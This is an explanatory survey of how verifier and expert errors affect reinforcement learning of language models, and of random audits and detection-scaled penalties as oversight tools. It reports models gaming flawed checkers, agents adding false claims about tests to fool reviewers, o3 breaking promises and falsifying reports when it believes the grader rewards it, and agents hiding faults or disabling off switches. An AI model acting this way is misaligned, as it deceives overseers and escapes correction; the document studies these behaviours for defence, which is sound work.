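Even a training procedure that follows the proof exactly can only reproduce the experts' verdicts, and experts make mistakes. People use the term "reward noise" for three different things, all of which can occur when a coding agent writes a fix with a timing fault. First, the audit coin determines whether an expert checks the fix, so the recorded reward varies randomly, but this variation averages out by design. Second, an expert who checks the fix may miss the fault, for instance by misreading a line, though a second reading would probably reveal it. Third, the whole team may be unaware of this kind of fault, in which case every expert passes it every time, however many fixes they audit.

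*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the particular prompt and output. The frequency of systematic errors can therefore change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

### How random slips change the average

Suppose a sound output deserves r = 1 and a faulty one r = 0. Experts pass a faulty output with probability a (a false positive) and fail a sound one with probability b (a false negative). Faulty outputs then receive a on average and sound ones 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

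average verdict = a + (1 − a − b) × r

The constant a acts like a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient, leaving the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b. In the example with two answers, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 reduce the true average update of 0.16 to 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112. If a + b is exactly 1, sound and faulty outputs are equally likely to pass and the model learns nothing. If a + b is greater than 1, faulty outputs are more likely to pass than sound ones, so training favors them.

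Auditing a random sample of outputs doesn't change this result, but random errors in the verdicts do make each audit less informative. A higher learning rate restores the size of the average update but also increases the noise. If the trainer subtracts 0.5 from each verdict before weighting it, these errors shrink the signal without changing the squared size of the verdicts, so the same precision takes 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many audits, or about twice as many in this example.

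By this arithmetic, double-checking is a poor use of expert time if slips are random. Suppose a and b are both 0.1 and a team has time for 300 readings. Single verdicts on 300 outputs are worth 300 × 0.8² = 192 error-free ones. If three experts read each of 100 outputs and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8 percent, but the 100 verdicts are worth only 89 error-free ones.

### When error rates differ between kinds of output

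The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every output. Suppose 60 percent of patches and 50 percent of rewrites are sound. Experts judge patches perfectly, but they pass 30 percent of faulty rewrites because rewrites are long. The average verdict is then 0.6 for patches and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 for rewrites, so training favours rewrites even though patches are more often sound. If the agent writes equal numbers of each, this happens with an overall false-positive rate of 17 percent and no false negatives, so the two error rates sum to far less than 1.

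Differences in error rates between prompts do less harm. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula with error rates that depend on the prompt. Each prompt's gradient is then multiplied by its own value of 1 − a − b, so it keeps its direction as long as that value is positive. The direction can change when experts are more lenient towards some kinds of answer than others to the same prompt.

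### Evidence that random errors mainly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors change only the rate of learning or also where it ends up. They model the answers to a prompt as a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. In the simplest version, with one of each, GRPO changes the share w of wrong answers at a speed of

−η × (1 − a − b)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

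where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of 1 − a − b alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as it is positive, the model predicts the same final accuracy with or without errors.

One experiment tested the effect of random errors by training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems while a program randomly flipped unit-test results. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

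| False positives (a) | False negatives (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold appears at the value given by the formula. The claim about final accuracy has weaker support, because the runs with errors were still less accurate when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested that claim on school mathematics with two smaller models. Sampling more answers per prompt did not close the accuracy gap caused by the errors.

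A lasting gap may come from the penalty many trainers add for moving away from the starting model, which Rad and colleagues left out of their runs. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the final accuracy of GRPO with such a penalty. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but leave the penalty at full strength. In plain REINFORCE, a trainer who knows the error rates a and b can restore the balance by multiplying the penalty by 1 − a − b too.

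Other experiments also found that training can tolerate considerable random flipping. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that models still learned to reason well with 40 percent of rewards flipped, where 1 − a − b is 0.2. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and inverted the test results for every answer in some groups. Average scores stayed within one point of the clean result of 0.890 with up to 20 percent of groups inverted and within about two points at 30 percent, but fell substantially at 40 percent.

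With only 90 validation problems, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points at a 20 percent error rate. Inverting every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error, because it reverses every GRPO advantage exactly and leaves the comparisons between answers intact. When the program inverted verdicts on single answers at a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.864, against 0.891 for whole groups. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they say does not model a persistent blind spot.

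### Evidence that wrong labels do lasting damage

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the reports of robustness to noise. They challenge, among others, a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5 percent of the accuracy achieved with correct ones. The reference answers were the model's own attempts that had been marked wrong, but Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

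They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program and a GPT-5 judge checked the labels against these answers, and the researchers inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 problems. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the truly wrong labels was 9.0 percent less accurate on the benchmark MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, with similar losses on two sets of competition problems. The model trained on wrong labels did no better than one that was rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. With only 10 percent of labels wrong, accuracy still fell by 1.5 percent.

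Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

They also object that random flips poorly describe a checker that follows rules. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker gives the same wrong verdict every time. The model can learn to give the wrong answer that the checker accepts, especially when it already tends to make that mistake. During training, the model's average reward was 149 percent higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, and its answers became less varied.

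### Why the results differ

The flip formula reconciles most of these findings when applied to each problem separately. On a problem with a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every right answer, so b = 1. It also accepts one particular wrong answer, so a is above 0 whenever the model sometimes gives that answer. The sum then exceeds 1, and training pushes the model toward the wrong answer. In a dataset where half the labels are wrong, the error rates averaged over all problems can still add up to less than 1, even though the model is learning the right answer to some problems and a wrong answer to others.

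The formula doesn't explain what happened when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels. With a close to 0 and b close to 1, the model should have learned almost nothing, but its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 percent below that of the untrained model. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may be part of the cause, since it gives a single lucky match in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9.

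Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in the verdicts on the same task, sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, started with a success rate of about 20 percent and reached about 90 percent with a correct checker.

| Error in the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random flips at moderate rates | Slower, similar final accuracy |
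| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Systematic false positives were worse because training did not push the models to avoid them. With the checker that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so there was little left to learn from.

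The outcome also depended on the behaviour that came with each trigger. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but produced worse results than accepting them on both sides.

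Egashira and colleagues then used a perfect checker on some training steps and a flawed one on the rest, which resembles sparse auditing. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep training from stalling, but it only delayed collapse. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. However, they gave the perfect checker's verdicts no extra weight, so at one step in ten the average reward was still weighted nine to one toward the flawed checker.

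### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction turns each observed verdict into an unbiased estimate of the true one. Solving the flip formula for r gives

corrected verdict = (observed verdict − a)/(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes about 1.29 and a fail about −0.14. Sound outputs then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and faulty ones average 0.

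The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the updates so that, on average, they point in the direction of the true gradient. It can do this by giving a passed output a weight of b and a failed one a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The updates for sound outputs then cancel on average, while faulty outputs get an average weight of −(1 − a − b) = −0.7.

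If the error rates are the same for all outputs, neither correction adds information in plain REINFORCE. The backward correction is equivalent to using a baseline and a higher learning rate, and these forward weights are equivalent to using a baseline of 1 − b. The backward correction helps when the trainer knows separate error rates for different kinds of output. In the example of patches and rewrites, it lowers the average for rewrites from 0.65 to (0.65 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.5, and training favours patches again.

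The error rates have to be estimated. Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck rejected answers, such as 12/36 where the reference answer is 1/3, and estimate the false-negative rate during training. Both of their corrections improved results in mathematics, and the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and gained up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

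Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true overall error rate on a dataset with half its labels wrong, and it still failed to recover the lost accuracy. The analysis of individual problems suggests the same result, because no single rate describes a mixture of right and wrong labels. In an audit, a team can measure random errors by having other experts repeat a random share of the verdicts. If all the experts make the same mistake, though, they will agree and the measured error rate will be too low.

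### Gains from random rewards

If the reward is a coin flip, a and b are both 0.5 and the formula predicts no learning. Yet Shao and colleagues reported large gains on MATH-500 when they trained Qwen-Math models with coin-flip rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) review the resulting dispute in *Exploration vs Exploitation* before giving their own explanation.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to the clipping of probability ratios. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 50 percent can gain up to ten percentage points before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 1 percent can gain only 0.2 points. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to produce, which helps if those tendencies are good. Other researchers found signs that Qwen-Math's earlier training data had included the test problems, so the random rewards might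 have brought out memorised solutions. Still others attributed the gains to flaws in the algorithms and the evaluation, and found that random rewards could make reasoning worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues derive a limit on the direct effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping does lower the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, but they find that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. In their experiments, random rewards also helped models from the Llama and QwQ families, so contamination of Qwen-Math can't be the whole explanation. They propose that the gains depend on how misaligned the random rewards happen to be with the true ones.

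A rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that expert verdicts are accurate. A team could run a control with the verdicts shuffled among the audited outputs, and count only the gain beyond that control as the experts' contribution.

### Which errors a model exploits

Whether an error does harm depends on how often the model produces the misjudged output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model with exact gradients and a single prompt in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case, each output has its own parameter, which changes in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. An error on a very unlikely output therefore hardly matters. An error also matters little if it leaves a poor output's reward below the current average, because training still makes that output less likely.

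Some errors even help training. Suppose half of an agent's fixes only hide the symptoms of a bug and deserve a reward of 0.5, 1 percent solve it and deserve 1, and the rest deserve 0. The average reward is 0.26. The push towards each kind of fix is its share of all fixes times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for hiding symptoms, but only 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for real solutions. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck around such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If an expert wrongly gives 0 for hiding symptoms, the average falls to 0.01 and only real solutions get a positive push.

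Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern for false positives. Training collapsed when they rewarded a phrase that was common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear before they could do much damage.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) directly compared generous and harsh errors. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a program could determine exactly which ones mattered. The team could therefore record every explanation's true score while training the model on a flawed score. The table gives true scores on new policies, averaged where there were two runs. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

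| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Score based on a policy with one rule missing | 0.858 |
| 5% chance of misreading each feature | 0.821 |
| Correct decision only, reasons ignored | 0.714 |
| 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.663 |
| No deduction for irrelevant features | 0.653 |

The reward in the last row measured whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize extra ones, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In one run, its score under the flawed reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. The missing rule did no harm because it shifted the scores much more than it reordered them. Random errors did a lot of harm. With ten features, a 15 percent chance of misreading each one spoils about 80 percent of explanations.

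Before training, the team measured how often each flawed reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. At the same rate of these mistakes, generous rewards did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software, generous errors again did more damage, but the size of the effect was unstable. The reward that ignored surplus features caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten new ones.

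A trainer could test experts in the same way by asking them to rank outputs with planted faults. That would show whether the experts tend to be too generous or too harsh, but only for the kinds of fault the trainer thought to plant.

### Wrong verdicts with large weights

A wrong verdict gets the same weight of 1/p as a right one. At an audit rate of 1 percent, an expert who passes a fix with a security hole gives it +100 instead of −100. If the mistake is a random slip, correct verdicts on similar fixes will eventually outweigh it, but many batches may pass before another similar fix is audited. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, describe the same danger in a training method that gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of 16 answers to a hard problem passes, its weight is 15. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence where the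 model has the fewest real successes to learn from.

Training can also make expert errors more common. Suppose some of an agent's faulty fixes come with a confident note about tests that it never ran. Experts catch 90 percent of faulty fixes without such a note but only 40 percent of those with one. If a pass earns 1 and a fail −1, faulty fixes average −0.8 without the note and +0.2 with it. The agent will in effect learn to persuade the expert by adding the note. On bugs that it can rarely solve, this may be the easiest way to earn a higher reward. A lower audit rate gives the agent fewer chances to learn this, but also slows the rest of its learning.

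Language-model judges already have this weakness. El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" can lead them to accept wrong solutions. A specialist who spends an hour checking a fix and runs the tests should be harder to fool. The experiments in this section don't show how much harder, because none of them trained a model on fresh verdicts from human specialists.

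A team can protect itself by choosing some audited outputs at random for a deeper audit, in which another expert ignores the agent's notes and tests the fix independently. If v is the ordinary verdict, u the deeper one and s the share of audits that get a deeper check, the recorded reward for an audited output is

(1/p) × [v + (D/s) × (u − v)]

where D is 1 if the deeper audit takes place and 0 otherwise. This is the doubly robust reward again, with the ordinary expert as the judge. Suppose p is 1 percent, s is 10 percent, and a faulty fix has fooled the ordinary expert. It gets +100 without the deeper audit and −1,900 with it, which averages to −100 over audited outputs and to the correct −1 over all outputs. But only one output in 1,000 gets a deeper audit, and the correction still misses any fault that the deeper audit misses too.

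## Penalties scaled to the chance of detection, and harm before the check

A weight of 1/p corrects for outputs that nobody audits, but not for faults that an auditor misses. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposes a penalty meant to cover both. He considers an overseer who has to reward an AI agent but often can't tell from an output whether the agent did something forbidden. The overseer needs a check that has some chance, however small, of detecting forbidden actions, and sets the penalty for a detected action in inverse proportion to that chance.

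### The algebra and the plagiarism example

Let d be the probability that the check detects a given forbidden action, and suppose an undetected action earns at most 1. If the penalty on detection is K/d, the expected reward is at most

(1 − d) × 1 − d × (K/d) = 1 − d − K

This is negative whenever K is at least 1. Doing nothing earns 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will prefer doing nothing to any action it knows is forbidden. Saunders cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty" to outweigh the profit of the offence.

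Saunders applies this to Christiano's example of an agent that has to write an original critical analysis using the books in a library. The overseer can read only a small fraction of the library, so it compares the analysis with a random selection of books. Suppose the library has a million books and the overseer reads 100. If the agent copied from one book, the overseer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding that book. With K = 2, the penalty is 20,000 and the expected reward for copying is about 1 − 2 = −1.

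### Detection probability and audit rate

The trainer sets the audit rate p in advance, but the detection probability d depends on what the agent did. If an agent copied from 20 books, d is about 20 in 10,000. An overseer who finds one copied passage doesn't know how many other books the agent copied from, and so doesn't know d.

In a code audit, d is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that the expert recognizes the fault. In an earlier example, experts caught only 40 percent of faulty fixes that came with a confident note, so these fixes averaged +0.2 under the usual weight. With an audit rate of 1 percent, d is 0.4 percent, and Saunders's rule with K = 2 raises the penalty from 100 to 2/0.004 = 500. Caught faults then contribute −2 to the average and missed faults still contribute +0.6, so the average falls to −1.4.

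The new average has the right sign, but it is lower than the −1 these fixes should receive. Inverse-probability weighting is meant to reproduce the average verdict, whereas Saunders's penalty is meant only to make forbidden actions not worth taking. To set the penalty, the trainer must also know the 40 percent figure, which takes deeper audits to estimate. If experts never recognize a fault, d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

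### What an uncertain agent would do

An overseer who doesn't know d could set the penalty for the hardest case, which in the library is copying from a single book. The penalty for every detected copy would then be 20,000. This deters an agent that knows it is copying, but Saunders objects that it gives bad incentives to an agent that is unsure. An agent that hasn't read the whole library might repeat a book it has never seen.

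His example is a choice between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post. Many more books discuss Shakespeare, so writing about him is more likely to overlap with existing books by accident, and probably with several of them. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

| | Shakespeare | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the analysis | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of accidental overlap | 5% | 1% |
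| Books involved in an overlap | 20 | 1 |
| Detection probability d, given an overlap | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Expected reward with a fixed penalty of 20,000 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| Expected reward with a penalty of 2/d | 0.90 | 0.18 |

With the fixed penalty, the agent writes about the blog post even though the Shakespeare analysis is worth five times as much.

Saunders also objects that the agent gains from making any fault harder to find. If it arranged the Shakespeare analysis so that an overlap would involve one book instead of 20, its expected penalty would fall from 2 to 0.1, even if an overlap were just as likely. The agent still has no reason to plagiarize on purpose, but its work becomes harder to check.

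A penalty of 2/d solves both problems, because the expected penalty is then twice the chance of an overlap, whatever d is. Saunders considers it unrealistic to assume that the overseer knows d, so he suggests using a lower bound instead. A bound that is too low makes the penalty larger than necessary, so known forbidden actions remain unprofitable. If the overseer can establish only that d is at least 0.05 percent for the Shakespeare analysis, the penalty is 4,000 and the expected reward is 0.60, so the agent chooses Shakespeare again.

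As Saunders acknowledges, this only partly removes the bad incentives. The agent still loses 0.3 because of the overseer's ignorance, and could recover it by lowering d from 0.2 to 0.05 percent. If it found a way to lower d to 0.01 percent while the overseer kept the old bound, the expected penalty for deliberate copying would be only 0.4, and the agent would gain by copying deliberately. The bound therefore must account for every method of concealment the agent might discover.

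A commenter in the forum discussion of *Improbable Oversight* pointed out that an agent that can't reliably avoid looking like a subtle plagiarist may do best by plagiarizing as obviously as possible, because obvious faults carry the smallest penalty. Someone noted in reply that doing nothing would still score better, and that the overseer can at least see blatant plagiarism.

### Training and deterrence

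The expected reward can affect an agent's behavior through training or deterrence. Training changes the agent through penalties it receives, so the agent must first produce the forbidden output and the overseer must catch it. Deterrence can work even if neither happens, but only on an agent that understands the rule, predicts the penalty and cares about avoiding it.

The forum discussion focused on this difference. One participant argued that if the chance of detection were below one in a billion, no penalty would occur during training, and the agent would turn out exactly as if the rule didn't exist. Another replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the expected penalty without experiencing one. The first participant objected that reinforcement learning agents acquire their goals through training, so the penalties have to occur during training.

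That participant also estimated that an agent needs σ²/ε² examples to learn the expected reward of an action to within ε, where σ² is the variance of the reward. In the library example, the variance is about 20,000² / 10,000 = 40,000. To get within 0.5 of the right value, the agent would have to copy about 160,000 times, and the overseer would catch about 16 of those copies. For a fixed expected penalty, halving the detection probability doubles the number of examples needed. Training programs that clip large rewards would also remove much of the penalty.

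One suggested shortcut was to show the agent artificial examples of plagiarism with the right penalties. The agent might then learn to avoid only the methods in those examples, but the overseer mainly needs protection against methods nobody has thought of.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared frequent mild penalties with rare severe ones. They trained models with one to two billion parameters to score well with a small, flawed reward model, and used two larger reward models to define true quality. In an audit, the true score replaced the flawed one, and the model received a penalty if the flawed score had been much too high. They varied the audit rate and the penalty size together so that the expected penalty stayed the same.

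Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent increased the trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with severe fines barely did better than no audits. The variance calculation predicts this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine, because more frequent audits also replaced more of the flawed scores with true ones. The team didn't weight those scores to compensate.

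Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only outputs whose flawed score exceeded another reward model's score by a fixed amount. This worked no better per audit than choosing outputs at random. Unlike random auditing, this rule has a threshold, and a small excess of outputs appeared just below it, a first sign that the model was learning to avoid a predictable audit.

In the classical theory of deterrence, only the expected penalty matters. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) traces this view to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, in which people comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit. It also describes a study of daycare centres where a fine for late pickups made parents late more often, because they treated it as a price. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites research showing that certainty of being caught deters people more than severity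 of punishment. An AI agent might not share these human tendencies, but a designer can't assume it will respond to Saunders's penalty as the algebra predicts.

### Learning to please the auditor

Deterrence works only on a model that considers what the auditor will reward, and reinforcement learning may produce one. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the developers' aims behaves the same as one that pursues the grader's approval, so both earn the same reward. When the grader makes mistakes, the model that seeks approval earns more. Seeking approval also works across many kinds of task, so a model trained on many tasks has more chances to learn it.

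In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took versions from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

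In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The models' choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so they had not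 simply become more responsive to authority.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But in most tests on models trained to please a known party, the method correctly identified that party. It also found a much stronger preference for the grader in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests than in the original model.

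This tendency has an advantage for spot-checking. A coding agent that anticipates the auditor might avoid a new way of leaking passwords even if no audit had ever caught that kind of leak. But it would have no reason to avoid faults it expects the auditor to miss. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that such good behaviour could lapse if the model realizes nobody is monitoring it. Penalizing the model may change only its beliefs about what earns a reward. If random audits continued after deployment, its outputs could still be checked.

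### When checking afterwards is enough

Even a perfect auditor who checks an output after the agent has acted can't undo any harm the action caused. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* says this doesn't matter in low-stakes situations. In these situations, a few decisions never matter much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

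His formal version defines ρ as the largest difference a single decision can make, assuming the system decides well from then on, and the delay k as the number of decisions the system makes before training on the latest data can affect it. The goal is to lose no more than about ρk√T over T decisions, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want.

If ρ is $10 and k is 100, the permitted loss over a million decisions is about $1 million, or $1 per decision, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100 million decisions, the permitted loss per decision falls to 10 cents, because √T grows more slowly than T. But if ρ is $5 million, the permitted loss over a million decisions is $500 billion, so meeting the goal would give little protection.

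Christiano argues that online training can meet this goal if it has an unbiased estimate of each decision's value, which random audits can provide. The standard proof covers only convex problems, where any local optimum is also the best solution. He expects a similar result for neural networks but doesn't prove one. Sparse audits also weaken the guarantee. In the convex case without delay, auditing 1 percent of decisions makes the bound about ten times as large, because the average squared size of the updates is 100 times as large.

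Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes a day, and one in 1,000 contains a confusing error message that costs $20 to fix. Another one in 1,000 publishes customer records, which nobody can make private again, at a cost of $5 million. Experts audit 1 percent of changes after they go live, and each verdict takes a week to reach the agent. Assume, generously, that the first penalty for each fault stops the agent from repeating it.

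| | Confusing message | Published records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases up to the first one audited | 100 | 100 |
| Further cases while the verdict is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Expected cost at a 1% audit rate | $2,140 | $535 million |
| Expected cost if experts audit every change | $160 | $40 million |

The weighted reward is unbiased for both faults. With the error message, the company can accept some mistakes and learn from them, and auditing every change would probably cost more than it saved. Auditing every change would still leave eight expected cases of the customer-records fault, because the experts review changes only after publication and the agent keeps working during the review.

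Deterrence could in principle prevent the first case, but it is least reliable for an act that would remove the overseer's power to impose a penalty, such as an agent disabling its own off switch. Saunders suggests stopping the agent at a random time and inspecting its memory for a plan to do this or an attempt to hide information. For this to work, the agent must start out safe and transparent, and the overseer must be able to detect any move away from that state.

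The more direct remedy is to check irreversible actions before they take effect. If five of the 1,000 daily changes can expose customer records and each review takes an hour, the company needs five expert hours a day to review them all. It can keep auditing a random 1 percent of the rest. This protects the records only if the company can recognize the dangerous changes beforehand and the experts catch the faults in them.

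*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a plan that combines advance checks with a setting designed to keep the stakes low. An AI agent does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Before they use the paper, it has to pass several rounds of debate, in which AI systems argue over whether it contains errors. The plan also calls for evaluating every action the agent takes, not a random sample, and retraining the agent at regular intervals.

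In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a system that works well but decides, once in a quadrillion decisions, to start killing people. A guarantee about average behaviour can't rule this out, because a single decision could do too much harm. He also warns in *Low stakes alignment* that low stakes alone don't make a situation safe. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which an auditor would recognize as harmful.

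## An experiment: training a language model with randomly audited answers

Moya and colleagues tested random audits by training a small language model with a cheap automated check, which they call the verifier. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and an audit shows whether an accepted answer is correct. Their paper first proves that no amount of data from the verifier can replace the audits.

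### Why the verifier's record is not enough

Suppose a test suite accepts two kinds of bug fix, A and B. In one possible world, A repairs the bug and B only hides it, and in another the reverse is true. If training starts in both worlds with the same model, tests and random numbers, the model writes the same first fix, receives the same reward and gets the same update, so its next fix is also the same. The two training records therefore stay identical however long training lasts.

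A monitor that works only from this record must give the same verdict on B in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. If it guesses at random, its chances of error in the two worlds add up to 1. It also can't tell whether there are any errors, because the record would look the same if both kinds of fix were sound. A change to training that makes B rarer removes errors in one world and correct fixes in the other. Therefore, no method based on the record alone, including the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

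These results rule out a guarantee, but a method may still succeed on a particular task. A reviewer who notices that a fix hard-codes the expected output is using information about correctness that the tests didn't supply. A language-model judge can add the same kind of information.

The paper also shows how accepted errors can become more common. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. Training raises the parameter of each accepted answer in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. If the error is more common than the correct answer, its lead grows, even though both receive the same reward. In a real model the answers share parameters, so training on correct answers can also make errors more or less likely.

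### The audit correction

Moya and colleagues audit each accepted answer with a known probability ρ and never audit rejected ones. Let R be the verifier's reward and c the true verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Z is 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. Each audited error contributes its score, ∇ log π, multiplied by 1/ρ, and all other answers contribute zero. The average over all answers is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. The trainer subtracts this from the gradient of the verifier's reward, which amounts to giving each answer the reward

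R − (Z/ρ) × R(1 − c)

Because the verifier accepts every correct answer, R is 1 whenever c is 1. Then R × c = c, so R(1 − c) = R − c and the reward becomes

R + (Z/ρ) × (c − R)

This is the doubly robust reward, with the verifier as the cheap judge. At an audit rate of 25 percent, an accepted error gets 1 if unaudited and 1 − 4 = −3 if audited, which averages to 0. A correct answer always gets 1 and a rejected one always gets 0.

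The trainer can strengthen the correction by multiplying it by a factor λ. But since answers share parameters, a strong push against errors can also suppress correct answers. The paper's remedy is projected audit correction, which removes the part of the correction along the gradient of the verifier's reward. The remaining correction has no immediate effect on how fast the share of accepted answers grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any share the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

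For example, a model with two parameters might have a gradient of (1, 0) for the share of accepted answers and (0.5, 0.4) for the share of accepted errors, which leaves (0.5, −0.4) for accepted correct answers. The table shows the average rewards each correction implies and how fast each share changes at the start of an update.

| Correction | Reward, correct answer | Reward, accepted error | Change in accepted | Change in errors | Change in correct |
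|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.09 | +0.41 |
| λ = 10 | 1 | −9 | −4.00 | −3.60 | −0.40 |
| λ = 10, projected | 6 | −4 | +1.00 | −1.10 | +2.10 |

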